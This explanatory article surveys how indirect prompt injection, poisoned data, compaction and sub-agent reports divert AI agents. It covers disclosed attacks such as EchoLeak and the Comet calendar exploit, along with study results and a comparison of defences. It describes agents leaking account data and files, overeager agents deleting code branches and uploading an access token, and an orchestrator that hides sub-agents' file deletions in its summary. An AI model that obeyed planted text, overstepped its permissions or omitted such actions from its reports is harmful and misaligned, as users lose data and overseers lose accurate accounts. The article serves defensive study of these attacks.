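# How prompt injection and poisoned content divert AI agents from their intended execution path

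## What is an agent's execution path, and what counts as leaving it?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in response to text. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and prepare reports, and much of that work requires an agent to read emails, web pages and files that strangers wrote. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An agent that reads such text may stop doing what its user asked and do what the text's author wanted. False information can mislead an agent in a similar way without containing any instructions. To see what either attack changes, we need a description of what an agent does on a normal run and some idea of which runs count as normal.

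### From text to action

A language model on its own only produces text. It can act because the software around it treats parts of that text as requests, called tool calls. If the model writes a database query or an email in the agreed format, the software runs the query or sends the email and returns the result to the model. The model's context is all the text it has when it chooses its next step. The context includes the user's task and the results of earlier tool calls, and it usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions for every run. For example, a support agent's system prompt might forbid discussing one customer's account with another customer.

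The process runs in a loop. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, describes the standard version: the model receives the system prompt and the task and answers with tool calls, the software executes them, and the model reads the results and either calls more tools or writes its final reply. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) puts much the same loop into a formula. Let x be the task, a an action and o an observation, meaning whatever comes back from an action. After t rounds the agent has a record τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), and its next action is

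aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action, and ~ means that the next action is drawn at random according to those probabilities. That action can depend on anything in the record, whoever wrote it.

### Steps and paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give this record a structure that suits questions about security. An execution path, in their definition, is the finite sequence of steps that an agent takes on one run of a task:

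P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A step is one model call, one tool call or one delegation to another agent. Each step is a triple of its type (which of these three it is), its input and its output.

A model call is a *stochastic* step because the same input can yield different outputs. That input is the whole context, including anything that earlier steps brought in. A tool call is a *deterministic* step only in the sense that the request follows a fixed schema. Its results can still vary, since the same web search can return different pages on different days. The concern with a tool call is which data it reads, changes or sends. A delegation is a *composite* step because the second agent produces its own path, so one step in the first agent's path may contain dozens of others.

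When a person steps in partway through a run, their action fits one of the existing three step types. Kaptein and colleagues count a structured approval as a deterministic step and a free-form reply as a stochastic one. Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide a run into steps, as long as tool calls, data accesses, outside communications and delegations are each visible separately. The paths the researchers have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and the implementation it describes is the platform of a company, Kyvvu. Those would be reasons for caution about reported results, but the definition doesn't depend on any.

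### The support ticket

One of their examples is a customer-service agent. Say that a support employee, who is the user here, hands it a ticket to resolve:

| Step | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve the ticket | deterministic | ticket number | the message |
| 2. Look up the account | deterministic | customer's identifier | account record |
| 3. Draft a reply | stochastic | the context so far | a draft |
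| 4. Check the draft against policy | stochastic if a model does it, deterministic if a fixed rule does | draft and policy | approval or objections |
| 5. Send the reply | deterministic | address and text | confirmation |

The agent also makes a model call between consecutive tool calls to decide what to do next. Counting these model calls makes the path nearly twice as long.

Anyone can write to a support desk, so the ticket is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered. Suppose this ticket contains a question about a bill and a stranger's instructions to disclose account data. In the version that Kaptein and colleagues discuss, the agent follows those instructions. Retrieving a ticket and answering a query are both legitimate actions for a support agent. The violation lies in the sequence, so Kaptein and colleagues want software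 to apply its rules to whole paths rather than single actions.

The agent cannot protect itself by ignoring the ticket, because the ticket explains the customer's problem and may include reasonable requests, such as to look at the March invoice first. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses authority to determine what counts as leaving the path. Untrusted content may supply information and even guidance for the task, but instructions in it cannot by themselves authorise a departure from what the user and the system prompt asked for. The agent may therefore follow the ticket's request to look at the March invoice first, but not an instruction to send the account record to a stranger.

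### Why there is no single correct path

A developer can't write down the five steps and treat any other sequence as a sign of attack, because an agent's steps vary from run to run even without one. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, and scaled the result so that 1 means identical. The average was 0.87. Agreement on the arguments, the details the model fills into each call, such as search terms and dates, averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word.

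Most of this variation did no harm. Differences in the sequence of tools predicted failure, but differences in arguments did not. Where a model's sequences were most alike, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A run counted as correct only if the agent called every tool the task required, so an agent that sometimes skipped one had both less consistent sequences and fewer correct runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tasks were short, with even the hard ones averaging about three tool calls.

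Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool outputs can lead an agent down a different path even when the model generates text without randomness. Consistency doesn't show that an agent performs well, since it can fail the same way every time.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that checking for tool calls in a set order proved too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Anthropic's sample test for a customer refund checks the result and a few rules. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, and the agent must have verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and sent a confirmation.

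An intended path is any path that serves the user's task within the rules, and there are usually many. An agent leaves the intended path when it takes an action that belongs to none of them. The support agent can read the ticket twice, check the account before or after the refund policy, or ask the customer a question first without leaving the intended path. But if it emails the account record to a stranger, it has left, even if the customer also gets a perfect answer.

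*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out two tests of whether an agent is serving its task. The first is whether the run as a whole still pursues the user's objective, and the second is whether each action contributes to it. In the paper's example, a user asks a cooking assistant for a recipe and its ingredients. Searching for recipes and checking the pantry are refinements of that task. Adding a new skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends one is drift, since the user agreed to buy food, not a pan. An assistant that suggests recipes while recording the conversation in the kitchen passes the first test but fails the second, because the recording doesn't contribute to the user's objective.

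"Within the rules" is harder to define. In another of their cases, the assistant is buying the ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line telling it which payment method to use. Paying is part of the task, so the action serves the objective. Siu and colleagues still call this a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet their formal definition of a secure action would allow it, because the definition excuses an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the task. Their verdict seems right and the definition too lenient, since an agent can serve the task and still make a decision that belongs to someone else.

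Rules can also have gaps. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy while handling a flight booking. The user got a better outcome than the test's designers had planned, and the run counted as a failure. Whether the agent left the intended path depends on whether the policy's wording or its purpose defines that path, which the concept of a path leaves open.

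### Direct injection, indirect injection and poisoned content

The name "prompt injection" comes from a time when most applications were much simpler than agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation if the source text contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The phrase had appeared on Twitter that May, but Willison popularised it. It is modelled on SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. The attacker types part of a command as input, and the database runs it. Developers were building software on GPT-3 in much the same way, by joining a user's text to their own prompt.

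In those cases the person typing was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked "what if it is not the user prompting?" By then applications were feeding search results, web pages and emails to models, so an attacker could leave instructions in that content for someone else's model to retrieve. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

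Direct injection arrives in input that goes straight to the model, such as the user's own message. The stranger's instructions in the support ticket are indirect, because the agent reads them in content it retrieves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" more narrowly, only for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection.

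An injection can affect more things in an agent than in a translator. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists the choice of tool, the arguments in a call and how the agent interprets earlier results. Yagubyan found that variation in arguments was harmless when nobody was trying to cause it. But an attacker may need to change only one argument, such as the address in step 5, and the sequence of tools would still look entirely normal.

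Agents sometimes should follow outside instructions. A recipe's oven temperature is an instruction from an unknown website, and a cooking agent ought to follow it. Siu and colleagues therefore call something indirect injection only if the instruction comes from a source without authority and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, emphasize authority. A seller's permission to publish text about a product does not give the seller authority to direct a customer's agent. This case complicates the second requirement, because a recommendation steered by the seller's text may be relevant, accurate and within the agent's permissions even though the agent is now working towards the seller's objective. Checking only whether the action is related to the task would not catch this.

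Poisoned content is retrieved or stored material that someone has altered to mislead the agent, using either instructions or false data. For example, the ticket may be harmless, but an outsider may have changed the refund limit in the policy document the agent consults at step 4. The agent then approves the wrong amount without following any instruction from the outsider.

### Jailbreaks and honest mistakes

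Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text.

A jailbreaker is a user who wants the model to produce something it should refuse to everyone. Direct injection also has a hostile user, which is probably why people confuse the two, and Siu and colleagues distinguish them by what the user wants. A customer who talks a support agent into explaining the company's internal pricing, against the developer's instructions, has carried out a direct injection rather than a jailbreak, because an internal auditor might properly ask for the same thing. A request for help with a biological weapon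 is an attempted jailbreak, because no user should get that help in any setting. In the ticket example, the user is an employee who only asked for help with a bill and attacked nobody.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user would approve, it misjudges what the action will affect, an injection has redirected it, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic's internal log has several cases of overeagerness. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

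These causes can produce the same step. A support agent that volunteers too much account data to be helpful might send the same email as one following the stranger's instructions. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, which does not require knowing the cause. Finding the cause means tracing the action back to the piece of context that produced it, which Siu and colleagues describe as an open problem.

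## How can text read at one step change what the agent does later?

A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Each time an agent chooses a step, the software sends the model the whole context again, with the latest result added at the end. An injected sentence in the first tool result is therefore part of the input to every later decision in that run, unless something removes it. The agent can act on the sentence several steps after reading it, which makes the cause hard to trace.

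### The support ticket, step by step

The table follows the support ticket through a run in which the agent obeys the stranger's instructions to disclose account data.

| Step | What it adds to the context | Effect of the stranger's text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | system prompt, list of tools, the employee's request | none, because the agent has not read it |
| 1. Retrieve the ticket | the question about the bill and the stranger's instructions | none yet |
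| 2. Look up the account | the account record | none visible, since the question also calls for a lookup |
| 3. Draft a reply | a draft | the draft contains the data the stranger asked for |
| 4. Check the draft | approval or objections | possible, if the checker also reads the ticket |
| 5. Send the reply | confirmation | the data leaves the company |

At step 1 the agent does exactly what the employee asked, and the stranger's text enters the model's context with the result. At step 2 the model looks up the account, which it would have done anyway to answer the question about the bill, so the run still looks normal. But the stranger's text requests account data, and the model can now follow that request because the lookup has added the data to its context. It then writes the draft with both the request and the data in context.

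If a model checks the draft at step 4 with the full context, it reads the stranger's instructions again, and they may influence its verdict just as they influenced the draft. A fixed rule that receives only the draft can't be influenced this way, but the draft alone doesn't show whether the recipient is entitled to the data.

The agent has permission for each of these steps, so the violation lies in how they combine. Following an instruction in the text it read in step 1, the agent sent data from step 2 to someone with no right to it. A rule against suspicious pairs of steps would not reliably separate leaks from legitimate emails. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an email to an outsider. This may be a leak, but a support agent may also properly send customers their own account data. Telling the two apart requires looking at the ticket, the record and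 the email together.

Even then, it may be unclear which piece of context led the agent to propose the email. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, suggest a counterfactual test, which checks whether the agent would still propose the action if the suspect content were cleaned and everything else stayed the same. For the ticket, the software would go back to the moment just after step 1, remove the stranger's instructions but keep the question about the bill, and let the model choose again without carrying anything out. If the agent no longer proposes disclosing the data, the instructions were probably responsible, though a single rerun could differ by chance because the model's choices are partly random.

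### A different tool, or the same tool with different arguments

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways injected text can divert an agent. In control-flow diversion, the agent calls a different tool than it otherwise would have. For example, the support agent might export a list of customers, which it doesn't need to answer a question about a bill. In data-flow diversion, the agent calls the expected tool with altered arguments, so it might look up a different customer's account at step 2. Both kinds can occur in a single run.

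The run in the table is a data-flow diversion. An email's text is an argument of the call that sends it, so an agent that puts too much account data into its reply still takes the same five steps in the same order. Control-flow diversion is easier to spot because it changes the list of tools the agent calls.

The formal definition in *AGENTSYS* covers both kinds but is too broad. Wen and colleagues compare a clean run τ with a run τ′ in which one tool result contains injected text. An indirect injection occurs, by their definition, when Δ(τ, τ′) > 0, where Δ measures how far the actions or the observations diverge. But two clean runs can also diverge, as happened in Yagubyan's repeated office tasks. The injected text is itself a changed observation, so on a literal reading Δ is above zero even when the agent ignores it. The definition works better if one compares only the actions, over many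 runs.

### Why the timing matters

An injected instruction that stays in the context gives the attacker more than one chance. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of following it at each decision. If only one decision remains, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If four remain and the chances are independent, the attacker succeeds at least once about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Assuming independence probably overstates the risk, since a model that has ignored a text once may well keep ignoring it.

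Wen and colleagues looked for this effect on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing agents against injection. They grouped the runs of an agent with no defences by length and by the round in which it first read the injected text. The percentages are the share of test scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Length of run | Text first read in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
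|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 rounds | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 rounds | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Text that arrived early succeeded much more often than text that arrived late, and first-round text succeeded more often in longer runs. Both results fit the explanation that each further decision gives the attacker another chance. The second column doesn't fit it, because text that arrived in round 2 succeeded more than twice as often in three-round runs as in four-round runs, although the longer runs left more decisions to influence.

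The likely reason is that the cells contain different tasks. In AgentDojo, the task determines when the agent reads the injected text, and some tasks may be easier to divert than others. Isolating the effect of timing would require moving the same text to different rounds of the same task. Early injections were more dangerous in this test, but the figures don't measure how much of the danger came from the text staying in the context.

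### Plans and summaries

In the ticket run, the stranger's request passes from step to step in the text of the ticket itself. Raw text like this preserves the most information about its origin, because the exact words remain and agents commonly mark them as a tool result rather than a user message. But the mark identifies only the tool, not the writer, and a ticket system may return a customer's complaint and a colleague's note through the same call.

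Agents also read text they wrote earlier. Suppose the support agent writes a plan after reading the ticket: look up the account, answer the question about the bill, send the account record. The third step came from the stranger, but in the plan it looks like the agent's own decision. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by marking a run as "attack-linked" only if its log shows that untrusted content got into something that should be protected, such as the agent's plan, memory, reasons for choosing a tool or messages to other agents.

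The paper applied the test to eight agent designs that all ran on the same model, and reports that attacks on planning broke security in 44% of cases on average. It's hard to know how reliable that figure is, because the paper puts the rate for attacks through prompts below 20%, yet one of its tables lists direct prompt injection as succeeding in at least 30% of runs on every design.

A summary can affect later steps more than a plan does because it replaces the text it came from. When a long run fills the context, many agents have the model summarise the work so far, then drop most of the history and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt tells the model to include progress and key decisions, constraints and user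 preferences, the next steps, and any data needed to continue, but not where any of these came from. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 such prompts from widely used agents and finds that most tell the model to include decisions and next steps. The model can easily mistake a stranger's request for one of those next steps and include it in the summary.

Models can mistake how much authority a statement carries even when nobody is attacking them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small open-weight models synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a ledger of which actions needed approval and from whom. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh instance continued the task with only the summary and the system prompt. Two AI readers agreed that 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's claimed a permission that didn't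 exist. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

Chu traced 42 of these false permissions. Twenty-one followed a remark by somebody with no authority to approve anything, such as a claim that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval. Another 18 followed an approval that the approver had later withdrawn. In both situations the model had the correct information in its context when it wrote the summary.

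To test whether the false permissions mattered, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and reran the next instance with neutral filler in their place. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7, and in a later set from 17 of 48 to 11. Chu chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, and the smaller second drop suggests that the first may overstate the effect. Still, unauthorised actions fell in both sets. False permissions were rare, but nobody was trying to cause them.

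In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested deliberate attempts on nine open-source coding agents, using planted text that posed as the user's approval. Five of the agents convert the conversation into one plain text before the model summarises it, and their summaries attributed the planted approval to the user in 87–100% of tests. The other four keep the sender of each message in a separate field, and their summaries never made this error. The planted text often survived in those summaries too, but it was attributed to a document. Most of the tests used staged conversations, although with the agents' real summarising prompts.

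Codex, one of the four, has a summarising instruction that doesn't mention sources, yet its summaries did not present the planted approval as the user's. Whether a summary preserves a text's origin seems to depend more on what the software gives the model to summarise than on the instruction it gives. Developers can also avoid losing the origin by keeping the sender in a separate field.

### Reports from sub-agents

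When an agent delegates a step, the second agent, or sub-agent, reads the source and sends back a report. The first agent, often called the orchestrator, may never see the original. If the support agent delegates reading the ticket, it gets only the information about the ticket that the sub-agent includes in its report.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured what is left out when one model reads files and reports to another. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questions about a store of files that included forged records. The forgeries contained false data but no instructions, and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it noticed in all 180 runs that the forged records had no stated origin, and it accepted the false claim once. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5,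 read the files and reported back, only 96 of the 180 reports mentioned the problem, and the orchestrator accepted the false claim 75 times.

Leaving out the warning seems to have made the orchestrator more likely to accept the claim. It did so after 54 of the 84 reports without the warning (64%) and 21 of the 96 with it (22%). But the sub-agents chose what to include, so the reports may have differed in other ways. With another kind of forgery, the reports left out the warning even more often, though the omission had no measurable effect on errors. Wang and Mannby also found that the orchestrator made about half as many rounds of tool calls when it delegated. It may therefore have had fewer chances to check the claim, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not test it separately.

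Claude Code accepted none of the false claims in 180 runs when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, so delegation alone did not cause the errors. The models also resisted explicit instructions in every setup where Wang and Mannby tried them. Their experiment therefore shows that a report can lose the signs of a text's origin, but it doesn't show an injected instruction succeeding.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reproduces a run in which a user asked for advice on Python programming from a local web page, and the page contained an instruction to delete a file. The sub-agent that fetched the page deleted the file and returned the advice. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, confirmed the advice and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator then gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the deletions.

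This is a single run, so it can't establish how often this happens. It does show that a report can omit an action as well as a source. The deletion is a step in the sub-agents' paths, so anyone who examined only the orchestrator's path would see two delegations and a good answer.

### Three disclosed cases

Security researchers demonstrated all three of the diversions described here in commercial products, and the published accounts mention no victims. Companies that sell protection for AI systems found at least two of the flaws. They have some interest in making the danger seem serious, but the products' vendors confirmed the flaws.

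**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email as relevant, its answer could send internal data to the attacker. The discoverers describe the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

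Copilot retrieved material and answered a question, as it was supposed to, so this resembles data-flow diversion more than control-flow diversion. Ravia calls it a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation led the model to use internal data without the user's consent. This was possible because the email and the internal data were in the same context, just as the ticket and the account record were after step 2.

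The repair took five months. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found more problems in May, and that Aim waited until June to publish. Microsoft said it had updated its products, customers did not need to do anything, and none had been affected. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the incident, also reports no use of the flaw outside research.

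OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails for information about a process for new employees. An email contained injected instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to an outside website. Nothing in the user's request called for that submission, so this was control-flow diversion. In testing with that request, the attack worked in 50% of attempts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, and the figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would work with other requests.

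OpenAI analyses such attacks as combining a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the email was the source and the ability to send data to a website was the sink. OpenAI's countermeasure, Safe Url, restricts the sink. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

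The case may be ShadowLeak, though OpenAI's account doesn't use that name. *ShadowLeak* (2025), by the security company Radware, describes a flaw in ChatGPT when connected to Gmail and the web, which OpenAI confirmed and fixed. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the report to 18 June 2025 and the fix to early August.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, published in March 2026, describes an attack that began with a calendar invitation. The target was Comet, Perplexity's browser, which has a built-in agent that can read pages and click on things for the user. The researchers, playing the user, asked Comet to accept the meeting. Comet read the invitation and then took several steps that accepting a meeting doesn't require. It went to an outside website that the researchers controlled, then searched the user's computer, opened a file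 of dummy passwords and sent the contents to the researchers.

In one version of the demonstration, Comet issued a warning only after the data had been sent. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning. There are no known victims, but an attack could be hard to detect. Zenity's companion post of the same name notes that because the agent acts with the user's own access, many of its actions would look legitimate in a company's logs.

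Zenity reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Within four days Zenity had found a way around it. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and two days later Zenity confirmed that it worked. Perplexity made Comet's agent ask for confirmation more often, but the main change was in the browser's code, which now prevents the agent from opening local files even if it tries to follow hostile instructions in an invitation.

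## Can poisoned content divert an agent without giving it orders?

In the three disclosed cases, an email or invitation led an agent to act for a stranger. An attacker can also divert an agent without giving it orders, by changing a fact it relies on. The agent then obeys only its user and developer and applies their rules correctly, but does the wrong thing because its information is false.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to resolve a ticket about a missing parcel. The developer has told the agent to refund the customer if the parcel is lost and to open an enquiry if the carrier has delivered it. The agent looks up the status in a spreadsheet that delivery contractors can edit. The parcel did arrive, but somebody has changed its status from "delivered" to "lost".

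| | True record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Status the agent reads | delivered | lost |
| What the rule requires | open an enquiry | refund the customer |
| Next tool call | message to the carrier | payment to the customer |

The spreadsheet contains no instruction, but the altered word determines which tool the agent calls, as in control-flow diversion. If the attacker had changed the customer's bank account number instead, the agent would have taken the usual steps and paid the wrong person. Only someone who knows where the parcel is can tell that the refund breaks the developer's rule.

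### How readily agents accept false results

This attack works only if the agent accepts the false value. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks that involved a web search, a sub-agent's summary or a calculation in code, and altered the relevant part of the tool's output. Plausible errors reached the final answer in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for calculations. When a search returned a false answer to a question that a model had answered correctly without searching, the model gave the false answer 56.4% of the time.

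Most of the 14 models were small or cheap. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on a subset of the search questions, and these models adopted the false answer about half the time.

The errors also carried into later steps. Six models that had to look up a fact and then calculate with it got more than 98% of the tasks right when the tool results were correct, but between 20% and 26% when both tool results were altered.

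The agents often noticed something wrong. Two Qwen models, whose full reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned a conflict in at least 87.9% of the calculations where they then gave the false result. But across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false search result or calculation included a warning to the user. A model without tools can still rely on what it knows. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading tool results can do worse than agents given none.

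### Salesforce's planted web sources

Yang and colleagues altered results that the agent was certain to read, but attackers on the open web must first get the agent to find their page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* examined both situations with two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that usually takes several searches per question. For each of 641 questions, Salesforce generated documents supporting a wrong answer that another model had given.

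In the first test, the researchers put a document containing a planted answer directly into the agent's search results. The agent gave that answer about 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from just over 20% to nearly zero. It made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth.

In the second test, the agent had to find the planted documents among more than 100,000 clean ones. The larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time when each question had one planted document, written to fit all of the question's criteria. The rate was 18.5% when each question had three less specific documents, each supporting a single fact.

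Agents that met planted content searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. Salesforce attributes this to the agents trying to confirm an answer they already had instead of looking for one. They often found no support for that answer but gave it anyway.

The questions were very hard for these models, so the results are difficult to apply to easier work. In the second test, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, but its accuracy fell by only 12.9 points, from 21.9% to 9.0%. Many planted answers therefore probably replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. An attacker may still benefit, since a wrong answer they chose is more useful to them than a random one. Salesforce's article also promotes the company's own protection for agents, so the company has a commercial interest in the findings.

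By contrast, the agents Yang and colleagues tested often made more tool calls after a false result. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Their models could already answer many of the questions, so a false result conflicted with an answer the model already had. On BrowseComp, the planted document may have given the agent its first complete answer.

More searching doesn't reliably help, though. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents for product recommendations and planted pages promoting invented brands. A prompt urging caution made the agents check more, but an agent that had already accepted a brand rarely dropped it after checking. The agents were also worse at recognising false evidence when the pages included ratings, certificates and other apparent support.

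For popular topics, an attacker may be able to predict which pages an agent will read and plant content there. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that agents writing reports on subjects such as investments and medicine kept relying on the same user-written pages, from sites like Reddit and Wikipedia. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know how the user will phrase the question.

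### From PoisonedRAG to research agents

Researchers studied planted facts before most of today's agents existed. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds the passages in a collection that best match a question, and the model uses them to answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million passages. On one standard set of questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The researchers chose false texts over injected instructions partly because detectors could already catch the instructions.

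In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) points out a weakness in that test. The system retrieved five passages per question, so the planted texts could fill all five places and leave the model with no contrary evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) had already shown that one planted text per question could be enough for an attack to succeed.

Korn planted one text per question and compared several systems built on the same model, GPT-5-mini. On questions each system answered correctly without an attack, simple retrieval gave the attacker's answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 43.8% for an agent that could search again and 24.4% for a system that compared passages across a much larger body of text. The early figures therefore overstate the danger to agents that can look for other evidence, but 43.8% is still a high failure rate.

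What an agent reads also influences what it looks for next, a weakness that simple retrieval lacks. In *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), false documents that a research agent read while planning changed the questions it went on to investigate, and those questions led it to more of the false documents. In a test of only ten queries, reminding the agent of the user's original question whenever it planned further research cut the weighted share of the report that repeated the false story from 38.5% to 18.3%.

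Timing seems to affect false facts and injected instructions differently. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted false documents at different stages of 100 research tasks. The agents' reports adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when the documents arrived at the start, 44.2% when they arrived during the research and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. An agent that encounters a false fact early has more steps in which to find evidence against it. Timing had little effect on Salesforce's agents, perhaps because they stopped searching so soon. In Wen and colleagues' test, injected instructions worked better when they arrived early.

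### Agent data injection

The planted documents in these experiments contained false claims about the world, but an attacker can also mislead an agent about who wrote a message or what the agent has already done. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) studies attacks in which a model treats an attacker's text as data from trusted software, such as the name of an email's sender. The agent continues with the user's task but works from the false data.

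Researchers have shown that poisoned content can divert commercial agents without giving them orders. A user asked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, to summarise product reviews, and one of the reviews led it to try to click the buy button. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment for one by a project's maintainer and proposed running a harmful command. In another case, the same three coding agents tried to accept a code change they hadn't reviewed. They asked for the user's approval first, but the reasoning they displayed relied on false data that made the change look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

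Choi and colleagues also tested six models from those companies outside an agent. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3–43.3% of attempts on records such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33.3–100% of attempts on web pages.

In a comparison of defences on AgentDojo, an agent built on GPT-5.2 faced 935 injected instructions and 108 data attacks. The injected instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, with or without extra defences. The data attacks succeeded far more often. The table gives the share of the 108 data attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

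| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| Model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Fixed plan, settled before the agent reads untrusted content | 40.7% |
| Unpredictable labels on genuine data | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, to read untrusted content | 25.0% |
| Rules that limit the agent's tool calls | 22.2% |
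| Strict origin tracking | 0% |

A fixed plan did little because it sets which actions the agent takes, but the arguments for those actions can still come from false data. Origin tracking labels each piece of data with its source and restricts what data from that source may influence. The strict version stopped every attack but reduced utility (the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed) from 86.5% to 36.5%. A looser version let 23.1% of the attacks through, which the researchers traced to a programming error that lost some of the source labels. The unpredictable labels and the rules on tool calls each kept utility above 81%, but neither stopped all the attacks.

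### Why defences that look for commands miss false data

The classifier in the table flagged 326 of the 935 injected instructions and none of the 108 data attacks. It detects text that resembles an attempt to command the model, and "lost" in a parcel record looks like any other status. Comparing the agent's action with the user's request doesn't help much either, because a refund is a reasonable response to a ticket about a lost parcel. The model that made this comparison flagged 14 of the attacks, but only one for the right reason.

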